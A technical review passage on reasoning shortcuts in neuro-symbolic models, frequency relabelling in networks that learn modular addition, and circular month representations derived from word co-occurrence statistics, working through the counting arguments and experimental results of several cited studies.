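Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, prove a theorem that turns the number of shortcuts into a counting problem. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that an image is an invertible function of its concepts and its style, such as the handwriting, so that the concepts can in principle be recovered from the image. The second is that the concepts determine exactly one correct output. Then the number of deterministic mappings with the lowest possible loss is

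Σ 1[β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data], summed over all α in A,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and A is the set of mappings that the network's architecture allows. The correct mapping is always among those counted, so the number of shortcuts is one less.

The choice of A strongly affects how many mappings fit the training data. When the training data for the three-bit rule include all eight combinations, four have the output 0 and four have the output 1. A network that reads the three bits together can send each combination to any of the four with the same output, which gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings. If the network has to read each bit separately and in the same way, only the correct mapping fits. When one network reads each digit separately in full MNIST-Addition, the pairs of equal digits are enough to rule out every incorrect mapping, because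 α(c) + α(c) = 2c forces α(c) = c.

Marconato and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch on complete data and keeping 30 runs with nearly perfect likelihood for each system. All of the three-bit runs and between 83% and 100% of the addition runs learned shortcuts when the networks read the concepts together, but none did when the networks read each concept separately.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, which includes a tool for counting the possible mappings before any training. For the three-bit rule, the tool finds 24 mappings when the training set is complete, which matches the six ways to reorder the bits multiplied by the four ways to flip none or two of them. With only one training example, it finds 192.

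The theorem covers only deterministic mappings. If two of them have the lowest loss, a network may also be able to blend them without increasing the loss, so there can be infinitely many shortcuts between them.

### A shortcut that adds five to every digit

Incomplete data can leave shortcuts even when the network reads each digit separately. MNIST-EvenOdd is a benchmark with eight sums, four of even digits and four of odd digits:

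0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12,
1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12.

Suppose the network reads 6 as t. Then it must read 0 as 6 − t, 4 as 10 − t, 8 as t + 2 and 2 as 8 − t. These are all digits from 0 to 9 only if t is between 1 and 6, so the even digits have six solutions. The odd digits also have six, and the two sets of equations share no digits, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 mappings, of which 35 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give the count as 7 × 7, but Takemura and colleagues' solver also found 35 shortcuts.

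Only one of the 35 shortcuts is one-to-one. It swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8, and 4 with 9. Every training sum has one digit below five and one that is five or above, so the network reads the small digit as five too large and the large digit as five too small, and the errors cancel. For example, it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3, which is still 12. None of the five swaps works without the others, so the swap test would miss this shortcut as well. A single training pair with two small digits, such as 1 + 2, would expose it, because the network would answer 13.

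The equations also imply that the even digits are either all right (t = 6) or all wrong, and the same goes for the odd digits. Of the 36 mappings, one gets all ten digits right, ten get exactly half right, and 25 get none right.

### What the trained networks learned

Marconato and colleagues trained three systems from scratch on these sums, ten times each. The first was DeepProbLog. The second, Logic Tensor Networks, scores how well the readings satisfy the rule using fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. The third used the semantic loss, which penalises readings that break the rule, and a separate trained layer that predicts the sum. The researchers measured F1, which combines the share of a network's answers for a class that are right with the share of the class's members it finds. F1 is 100% when both shares are 100%.

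DeepProbLog scored 85.1% on the sums and 0.1% on the digits. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1% and 0.3%, and the semantic loss scored 99.3% and 0.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 10% on the digits, so the networks were misreading them systematically.

A confusion matrix has a row for each true digit and a column for each digit the network predicts. A network that classifies every digit correctly fills only the diagonal. One with the add-five shortcut would fill one cell in each row and column, five places away from the diagonal. But in their best runs on the sums, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three columns, so they had merged digits rather than simply swapped their labels.

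Exactly two of the 36 mappings use only three digits. One uses 3, 5 and 7, the other uses 2, 4 and 6, and both misread every digit. The start of training may explain why networks end up near these two mappings. At first the network gives all ten digits about the same probability. A picture of 0 appears only in pairs that add up to 6, so the first training steps push its reading equally towards every digit from 0 to 6, a range centred on 3. This explanation is untested, but these early steps would favour readings near the middle over the extreme ones that the add-five shortcut needs.

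Bortolotti and colleagues found much the same on their version of the benchmark. DeepProbLog scored 94% on the sums and 6% on the digits, averaged over ten runs. They also measured concept collapse, the share of the available concepts that the network never uses. It was 0.61 for DeepProbLog and 0.70 for Logic Tensor Networks; a network that used only three of the ten digits would score 0.70. But collapse doesn't reveal a pure relabelling. A network with the add-five shortcut uses all ten digits, so it would score zero, the same as a network that reads every digit correctly.

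None of these experiments measured distances between the digits' embeddings. A network that classifies both 0 and 6 as 3 may still separate images of the two digits in its last hidden layer, with a head that assigns both the same label. A network with the add-five shortcut could have the same geometry as a correct one and differ only in the order of its head's ten vectors.

The same problem occurs in driving tasks, where it matters more. SDD-OIA, also part of rsbench, consists of computer-generated traffic scenes. The network detects concepts such as red lights and pedestrians, and a rule determines whether the car may go forward, stop, or turn left or right. Since the car must stop for both pedestrians and red lights, a network can confuse the two and still produce the right action. DeepProbLog scored 80% on the actions and 49% on the concepts, with a collapse of 0.86. Bortolotti and colleagues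 then changed the rule so that the vehicle could cross red lights in an emergency, which means an ambulance that mistakes pedestrians for red lights could drive at them. DeepProbLog's score on the actions fell to 62% under the new rule.

On BDD-OIA, a similar task with real dashcam images, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the 21 concepts. For some actions, the network classified every combination of concepts in the same way. If it classifies the concepts together, at least 10^900 mappings fit the rules.

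### When concepts shift as new tasks arrive

All the networks so far learned their concepts in a single round of training. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) trained one network on a series of tasks that share the same concepts, which is closer to fine-tuning.

The simplest illustration uses a rule for whether two objects are the same colour. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the network learns to label both correctly. The second contains only green and blue objects. If the network happens to label green objects "red" and blue objects "grey", it already gets every answer right, so the loss does not push it towards the labels "green" and "blue". The network then uses two labels for four colours, and would treat a red object and a green one as the same colour if a later task showed them together.

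Under this rule, all 3,628,800 one-to-one renamings of the ten colours leave every answer unchanged. Even a network that had named grey and red correctly could swap them during the second task without changing any of its answers on the first.

Storing old examples and replaying them during later training, the usual defence against forgetting, doesn't help here if the network replays only the answers. The full benchmark, CLE4EVR, has five tasks, each with two new colours and two new shapes, and the network must say whether two objects match in colour, shape, both or neither. Marconato and colleagues combined DeepProbLog with dark experience replay, a method that stores the old network's predicted answers and trains the new one to reproduce them. Without concept labels, accuracy was only about 25% on unseen combinations of the training objects.

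In a two-task version of the digit sums, the first task has the four even sums above and the second has every possible sum of two odd digits. The second task includes doubles such as 3 + 3, so its sums determine the value of each odd digit, but neither task determines the values of the even ones. Accuracy on unseen pairs was about 10%. If all unseen pairs were equally common, a network that classified every odd digit correctly and misclassified the even ones consistently would get about 6% of them right. The result fits that pattern, although a network that could not tell the digits apart could score about as low.

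Adding concept labels to these replay runs improved the answers but barely improved the concepts, whose accuracy over all the tasks stayed between about 20% and 50%. According to Marconato and colleagues, the network learned good concepts for one task and then corrupted them while fitting the next. This is the closest these experiments come to categories changing places during fine-tuning. But it is evidence of names drifting, which may include merging, and the researchers didn't check whether the hidden geometry was preserved.

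The proposed remedy, COOL, replays the concepts as well as the answers. For each stored input, it keeps the old network's probabilities for every concept and penalises the new network for departing from them. By a theorem in the paper, the average loss over all the tasks is at most a weighted sum of three terms: the new network's loss on the current task, the old network's loss on the earlier tasks, and a constant times the total change in the concept probabilities. Keeping those probabilities stable is therefore enough to protect the earlier tasks, if the old network did well on them. It isn't necessary, since a shortcut that fits all the old rules would protect them too.

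Keeping the old readings stable helps only if they were right, so COOL also needs some concept labels at the start. Labels for 1% of the training data were enough, or about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the coloured objects. Compared with dark experience replay, COOL raised concept accuracy by about 30 percentage points on the digits and 60 on the objects. It keeps the readings stable but not the embeddings, so the features could still change as long as the head changed with them.

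Fine-tuning without replay failed differently. Marconato and colleagues tested it on a series of nine tasks, each containing the pairs of digits that add up to one of two consecutive sums. This series has no shortcuts, and DeepProbLog reached about 99% accuracy on the digits when it trained on all the tasks together. When they fine-tuned it on one task after another, its digit accuracy ended at 6.7%. The last task has sums of 16 and 17, which involve only the digits 7, 8 and 9, so training on it did nothing to preserve the readings of the other seven. This is ordinary forgetting, so a fall in concept accuracy during fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that categories have changed places.

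### What each remedy removes

The remedies can be compared in theory and in practice on MNIST-EvenOdd, because all 36 mappings are known. The table's second column was calculated directly, and the last two columns give the F1 scores that Marconato, Vergari and colleagues measured for DeepProbLog.

| Remedy | Mappings left | F1 on sums | F1 on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 85.1% | 0.1% |
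| Reconstruction | 4 | 79.8% | 0.1% |
| Entropy term | 2 | 98.1% | 0.1% |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 1 | 84.9% | 0.1% |
| Entropy term and labels | 1 | 91.9% | 88.0% |
| All three | 1 | 95.4% | 96.2% |

In reconstruction, a second network must redraw the images from the digits the first network read and a description of the handwriting. This penalises merging, because a network that reads both 0 and 6 as 3 has lost the information needed to redraw them. But it can't remove the add-five shortcut, which loses no information. In this experiment the second network drew both digits at once, which also allows two mappings that merge digits. In one of them, the first network reads both 0 and 8 as 4, but the second can use the neighbouring digit to tell them apart, because in the training data 0 appears only next to 6 and 8 never appears next to 6.

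The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten digits about equally often. This discourages merging digits, but it rewards the add-five shortcut as much as the correct mapping. With this term, DeepProbLog scored 98.1% on the sums and 0.1% on the digits, as a network with the add-five shortcut would. A mapping that merged digits and misread all of them would score the same, so these scores don't prove that the shortcut occurred.

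Concept labels are the most direct remedy. Reading 4 correctly forces t = 6, which fixes all the even digits, and reading 9 correctly fixes all the odd ones. In theory these two labels remove every shortcut, yet DeepProbLog still misread nearly everything, including the 4s and 9s. The counting theorem identifies the mappings with the lowest loss, but gradient descent can get stuck before reaching one. The same labels worked once the entropy term discouraged merging. This combination also brought Logic Tensor Networks to 98.6% on the digits, but the semantic loss reached only 41.5%.

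Labels are also expensive and sometimes wrong. On BDD-OIA, adding concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. The labels failed for left turns, where annotators had marked many of the relevant concepts as absent.

Training on several tasks at once rules out any mapping that fails one of them. Marconato and colleagues tried this with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums alone allow one incorrect mapping, which turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products alone allow the network to read 2 as anything, since 2 appears only next to 0. Only the correct mapping fits both. DeepProbLog scored 0% on the digits when trained on sums, 37.6% when trained on products, and 99.8% when trained on both. But a second task helps only if it rules out a mapping that the first allows. Adding the task of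 saying whether each sum is even would not have helped, because the answer follows from the sum.

Ensembles aim only to make a system's predictions uncertain when the data don't settle which concept is right. One method, BEARS, trains several networks, encourages them to assign different concepts to the same inputs, and averages their predictions, so the result is uncertain wherever the data allow more than one assignment. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf compared it with a simpler method on pictures of the digits 0 to 5. Their rule gave 0 its own output, gave 1 and 2 a shared output, and gave 3, 4 and 5 another, which leaves 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 one-to-one relabellings that preserve every answer. The simpler method averages a single network's predictions over all 12. This keeps the probability of each output the same but splits it equally among the digits that share that output.

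Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On the five ambiguous digits, it was 0.588 for an ordinary network, 0.102 for a BEARS ensemble of five networks and 0.013 for the averaged network. Pushing the ensemble's members harder to differ lowered its accuracy on the outputs from 99.7% to 67.8%. Averaging avoids this loss but requires the rule's symmetries in advance, whereas BEARS can work without them. Neither method finds the right names for the digits. For a picture of 1, the best either can do is give 1 and 2 equal probability, and choosing between them takes a label or another task.

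## Modular addition: the same circle with the numbers in another order

In the digit sums, a fixed rule did the adding and the networks only had to read the digits. A network that has to learn addition must also find an arrangement of the numbers that makes adding easy. For addition modulo p, many arrangements work equally well, and they differ only in where each number goes.

Addition modulo p is addition on a clock face with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. Sums of p or more wrap round past 0, so 5 + 4 = 2 when p = 7. In the standard experiment p is a prime number, and a small network receives two numbers and must output their sum. Each number has its own embedding, which starts at a random position, so at first the network has no information about which numbers are neighbours. After training, the embeddings usually form circles, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number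 k is the circle's frequency, meaning the number of times you go round the circle when you count from 0 to p. (Language models also learn circles for months and weekdays from ordinary text.)

### Why every frequency works

A network can add on such a circle by adding angles. For every k from 1 to p − 1, the angles of a and b add up to 2πk(a + b)/p, which is the angle of a + b. Since p is prime, multiplying by k never sends two numbers to the same point, so changing k only relabels the same p points, putting the numbers in another order.

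With p = 7 and k = 3, the number a goes to position 3a modulo 7:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers go round the circle in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. Each step adds 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in general, neighbours on a circle of frequency k differ by the inverse of k modulo p. Addition still works on the reordered circle. To add 2 and 3, add their positions, counted from 0. These are 6 and 2, which add up to 8 and wrap round to 1, the position of the number 5.

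Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so seven numbers have three different circles. Moving from one to another changes the geometry, as the distances on a circle of radius 1 show:

| Difference between the two numbers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or 6) | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 2 (or 5) | 1.56 | 1.95 | 0.87 |
| 3 (or 4) | 1.95 | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Seven numbers can be placed on seven points in 5,040 ways, but adding positions works in only 42 of them. These 42 orders put the number a at position ka + s, with six choices of the multiplier k and seven of the shift s. Fourteen of them are rotations and mirror images of the ordinary clock face, and the other 28 change the geometry. Exchanging two numbers in the original order never works, because it leaves five numbers in place, while each of the other 41 orders leaves at most one.

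A network can change frequency without changing its average loss over all p² pairs or the total size of its weights. Suppose we start with any network that adds correctly and give each number a the embedding and output vector that previously belonged to ka. The new network treats the pair (a, b) exactly as the old one treated (ka, kb), so the individual losses over all pairs are the same values in a different order. If training uses only some of the pairs, the two networks' training losses are only approximately equal, because the old network may have had a slightly different loss on the corresponding pairs (ka, kb).

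The output vectors have to move too, because the network chooses the answer whose vector best matches the combined angle. Suppose the embeddings have frequency 3 and the output vectors have frequency 1. The combined angle is then at position 3(a + b), so the network answers 3(a + b) instead of a + b. It would answer 6 to 1 + 1, and would be right only when the sum is 0.

Rotations follow a slightly different rule. If every embedding moves s places round the circle, the sum of two of them moves 2s places, so the output vectors must move twice as far as the embeddings. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed the same doubling in individual neurons. They trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights formed a cosine wave across the numbers, and its output weights formed another of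 the same frequency with twice the phase.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) likewise describes embeddings and last-layer vectors on matching circles, with the last layer usually becoming organised first.

### Which frequencies networks choose

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models, on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. The network first memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also began to answer the remaining pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Its final embeddings had circles at six frequencies, and later layers used five of them. Four more runs with different random seeds ended with different sets of frequencies.

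| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

There are 56 possible frequencies. If each run had drawn its set at random, the ten pairs of runs would share about 2.8 frequencies in total, on average. They share three, so these runs give no evidence that some frequencies are better than others.

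One circle would be enough for perfect addition, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. On the circle of frequency 14, the number 8 is next to 0, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. An answer that is off by 8 therefore scores 0.998 of the maximum. At frequency 35, 8 is almost opposite 0, and the same answer scores −0.990. The networks benefit from having several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, because adding the scores leaves the correct answer well ahead.

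Ding and colleagues studied what determines which frequencies a network uses, with trainable embeddings and p = 59. Random embeddings contain a weak trace of all 29 possible circles, one per frequency, and three to five of these survived training. The stronger a frequency's initial trace, the more likely it was to survive (a correlation of 0.85). Strengthening or weakening one frequency before training raised or lowered its survival rate. So the random starting weights largely determine which of the equally good frequencies survive.

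He et al. proved a similar result for single neurons in a simplified setting, where the frequencies within each neuron compete and the one with the best combination of initial size and phase wins. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) showed that a single ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay need not settle on one frequency.

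The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. The network that He and colleagues trained used all 11 frequencies available modulo 23, and *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had already constructed an exact solution from a complete set of frequencies. Transformers use far fewer. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), about four frequencies held 90% of the power in a transformer's embeddings, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention, used most of the 48 available.

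In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that an MLP also switches to a small number of frequencies if it has trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. They don't know why, but they proved that a few frequencies are enough. By their formula, for addition modulo 113, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of scoring the correct answer above every other by a tenth of the maximum score.

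*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that two MLPs with different activation functions shared two of their five strongest frequencies modulo 97, and suggests that the networks had found a common solution. The overlap is weak evidence for this, since two random sets of five frequencies would share at least two about 8% of the time. Both runs also used seed 0. If that gave them the same initial embeddings, we would expect some overlap based on the results of Ding and colleagues.

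### Finding the frequency when the plot looks disordered

In a flat plot of the k = 3 circle, the seven points are evenly spaced, but a line joining them in numerical order forms a seven-pointed star. With 113 numbers, the labels seem to be in no order. If a network has several circles and two of them vary by similar amounts, PCA can't separate their planes, and its plots may mix the two circles. Ding and colleagues found that PCA only loosely approximated the circles in their networks.

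A Fourier transform avoids both problems because it uses the numbers' names. Write Eₐ for the embedding of the number a. For each frequency k, compute

F_k = Σ Eₐ e^(−2πika/p), summed over a from 0 to p − 1,

and then the squared length of F_k, which is the signal at that frequency. The exponential factor rotates each number's contribution backwards by the angle it would have on a circle of frequency k. If the embeddings contain that circle, the contributions line up and add to a large total. Otherwise they cancel.

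For a perfect p = 7 circle of radius 1 in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, the signal is 24.5 at k = 3 and zero at k = 1 and k = 2. In the ordinary order, all of the signal is at k = 1. Swapping 0 and 1 in the ordinary order lowers the signal at k = 1 to 19.8 and raises it to 1.8 at k = 2 and 2.9 at k = 3. The transform therefore distinguishes a change of frequency, which leaves a single sharp peak, from a swap that breaks the pattern. But it can't distinguish k from p − k, and rotating the whole circle doesn't change the size of the signal.

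A peak in the embeddings doesn't prove that the network uses that circle. In their main run, Nanda and colleagues found one peak at a frequency the network didn't use, which they identified by also applying the transform to the weights leading to the output. When they removed the key frequencies in their four other runs, the test loss rose from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 of uniform guessing. Removing all the frequencies except the key ones lowered the loss. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds a useful control to this kind of test by comparing the removal of the strongest frequencies with the removal of the same number chosen at random.

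### Have networks with different frequencies learned the same thing?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks with the same kind of circle can add in different ways. The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two embeddings, which lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. The method works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read.

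Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with constant attention and one with ordinary attention to add modulo 59. The constant-attention transformer behaved like the pizza algorithm and had three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. It answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with a single circle and 91.4% with all three. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs from its isolated circles, and the clock formula for about 75%. The ordinary-attention transformer behaved like the clock algorithm and reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

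The pizza network also had weaker circles at twice its main frequencies. Numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle are close together on its weaker counterpart, so the weaker circles could handle the difficult pairs. But they had little effect on the answers by the end of training. Both algorithms work at any frequency, so the choice between them is independent of the order of the numbers.

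Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed that the two are really different. They grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Across 703 networks of each type, the statistics for the two kinds of transformer were almost identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

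Their evidence for a shared early geometry is strong, but the networks still differ. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs. On their scale, where 0 means the difference explains all the variation and 1 means it explains none, the value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. So later layers can apparently use similar discs in different ways.

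To handle networks that use different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues multiply every number by the inverse of a neuron's frequency. This turns any frequency into 1 and so undoes the relabelling. After this step, neurons from MLPs, pizzas and clocks look much the same. They argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and only the correct answer is in every circle's group.

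This is a good argument that the networks share a method, but it uses a separate multiplier for each circle. Relabelling a whole network multiplies all its frequencies by the same number. Relabelling can always match two networks with one circle each, but it usually can't match networks with several circles.

In the table of seeds, for example, the main run has five key frequencies and seed 2 has three, so neither can match any other run. Seeds 1, 3 and 4 have four each, but no multiplier turns any of these sets into another, even if k and p − k count as the same frequency. The same is true of four networks that Nanda and colleagues trained modulo 53, which have three key frequencies each. None of these networks is a relabelled copy of another, and the overall geometry of their circles differs even when the labels are ignored.

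So the networks may share a method and still have different representations, which matters when transferring a probe between them. A probe trained on a network where 8 is close to 0 could fail on a network whose main circle has frequency 40, where the neighbours of 0 are 48 and 65.

### Would the old frequencies return after retraining?

All the networks above started from random weights. Their differences show that training from random weights can lead to different frequencies, but not that a trained network would later change its frequencies. The direct test would be to disturb or partly reset a trained network, train it again and compare the frequencies before and after. No such experiment appears to have been published.

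Ding and colleagues came closest, by editing the embeddings before training. They trained a network once to find which frequencies were strongest at the end, then went back to the same initial embeddings, deleted all but one or two frequencies, and trained again. When they kept only the strongest frequency, some of the deleted ones returned during training and the network ended with four circles. When they kept the strongest two, the network learned the task with just those two. When they kept one or two random frequencies, the network ended with at least three circles. A frequency deleted from the initial embeddings can therefore return during training, although starting strong helps a frequency survive.

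These results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning on the same task would preserve the old frequencies, since their circles are already large and the others have almost vanished. Resetting only the embeddings might not change the frequencies, because the output layer would still have the old ones and the embeddings must match them for the network to add correctly. Resetting both would make new frequencies more likely, though the layers in between could also retain traces of the old ones. These are all predictions.

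Several studies have reused parts of trained networks, mainly to learn about grokking or speed it up. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) trained new networks around frozen parts of old ones, but frozen embeddings necessarily keep their frequencies. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) transferred embeddings from a weaker trained model to a new one. It also found that a network given Fourier embeddings modulo 113 generalised as soon as it had memorised its training data. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) found that the pattern of weights kept when pruning a trained network aligned with the periodic patterns in those weights. A network retrained with the same pruning pattern might therefore favour its old frequencies.

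Changing the training data might be a better test. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) showed that a network that has learned to generalise can return to memorising after further training on a small enough dataset. Restoring the full data and letting the network generalise again would show whether it returns to its old circles. The frequencies would need checking before restoring the full data, because the network could lose accuracy and still have its old circles. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained with many wrong labels had an accuracy of 0.40%, but an idealised network built from the phases of their weights reached 95.8%.

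## Months and weekdays: circles learned from text and reordered by a prompt

When a network learns modular addition, its random starting weights largely determine the order of the numbers on its circles. Language models also form circles for the months and the days of the week, but the largest of these circles follows calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this order to how often the names appear near each other in text.

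### From word counts to a circle

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one embedding for each word, using only how often pairs of words occur close together. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of the words on their own. The quantity that matters is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. To a good approximation, training makes the inner product of two embeddings match Mᵢⱼ as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

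Karkada and colleagues assume that, for months, M depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it moved one place along, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Here is one for the four seasons, with made-up values:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
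|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. The list (1, 0, −1, 0) is one example. The spring row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the summer row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the other two rows give −0.8 and 0, so the result is 0.8 times the original list. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue because shifting every season by one doesn't change the matrix.

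These two lists are the cosines and sines of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons go round a circle in order. The embeddings use the same lists, but each list is first scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, so the circle has radius 0.63.

The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The first has the same value for every season, so it doesn't affect distances. The second slightly raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter. In three dimensions, this bends the circle into a saddle, and the circle of months bends the same way.

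For n words, the eigenvectors of any symmetric circulant matrix are the cosines and sines of 2πkj/n, where j is the word's position and k is the frequency. The co-occurrence counts determine only the size of the circle formed by each cosine and sine pair. Month co-occurrences fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, which makes the k = 1 circle the largest. It therefore appears first in a PCA plot, with the months in calendar order.

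Karkada and colleagues found circles of the predicted form in embeddings computed from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The proof covers only word embeddings, so for language models the evidence is that the activations match the predictions. Neither test involved fine-tuning, because the researchers calculated the embeddings directly from the matrix and Gemma was an ordinary pretrained model.

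### What keeps each month in its place

If the embeddings reproduce the matrix exactly, the squared distance between two words is Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ. A relabelling of the months therefore preserves the geometry if it preserves their co-occurrences. Twelve months have 479,001,600 possible orders. If neighbouring months occur together more often than any other pair, only 24 of these orders preserve the geometry: 12 shifts round the calendar and 12 reversals. Swapping only June and July changes the geometry. Multiplying every month's position by five preserves addition modulo 12, but it also changes the geometry because it puts January and February five places apart.

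If the counts were perfectly symmetric, nothing would distinguish January's place from July's. Real text is less regular, partly because "may" is also a verb. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this pulled May so far off the circle that Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the axes. As on the hexagon of hues, with one irregular place, only two orders preserve the shape: the original and its mirror image across the line through May and November. In Gemma, the distortion faded in later layers when the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

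Seasonal words give much more information. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. If the months shifted by six places while the other words stayed in place, December would be next to "beach". The seasonal words could shift too, but each would then need a counterpart six months away with the same co-occurrences, which is unlikely in a real vocabulary.

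Karkada and colleagues tested how much the months depend on these other words. In the matrix, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which they describe as equivalent to removing every sentence that mentions two months. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (again leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products stayed close to their original values.

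The change affected only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. Many other words vary with the time of year, and together they produce a strong yearly pattern that changing a few entries hardly affects. In a smaller test, ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. By this reasoning, new text that mentioned the months together in a different order would leave most of the evidence for the old order in place.

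Historical years lie on an open curve instead of a circle, so symmetric statistics would allow only one relabelling, which reverses the order of the years. Real text breaks that symmetry too, and the curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses far more than other years.

### Bach's chords and other symmetries

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. A set of relabellings is a group if any two of them combine to make another in the set and each can be undone. If a group leaves a family's co-occurrence counts unchanged, it determines which shapes the embeddings can contain, and the counts determine the size of each shape. Storan and colleagues call a family like the months a torsor, or "a group that has forgotten its identity element", because the steps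 between the months are fixed but no month is marked as the starting point.

One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion swaps major chords with minor ones. Together they give 24 ways to relabel the chords. The assumption that all 24 leave the co-occurrence counts unchanged accounted for 82.2% of the variation in the chord matrix, compared with 83.0% when only the 12 transpositions were assumed to do so. The counts therefore barely distinguish major chords from minor ones. The fit wasn't due to chance, since none of 2,000 random relabellings came close to it.

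In the plane where the embeddings varied most, the chords formed the circle of fifths, in which C major is next to F and G instead of C sharp, which follows C on the piano keyboard. If we number the notes by semitone, this is a circle of frequency 5. The theory predicted the chords' positions in this plane with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Here the frequency depends on which chords Bach used together, not on random starting weights.

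### Putting familiar words on a new graph

A prompt can also rearrange a model's representations of words. Prompts change the model's activations but not its weights, so this isn't fine-tuning, and the next conversation starts from the old arrangement. But it shows which arrangements a trained network can produce with its weights fixed.

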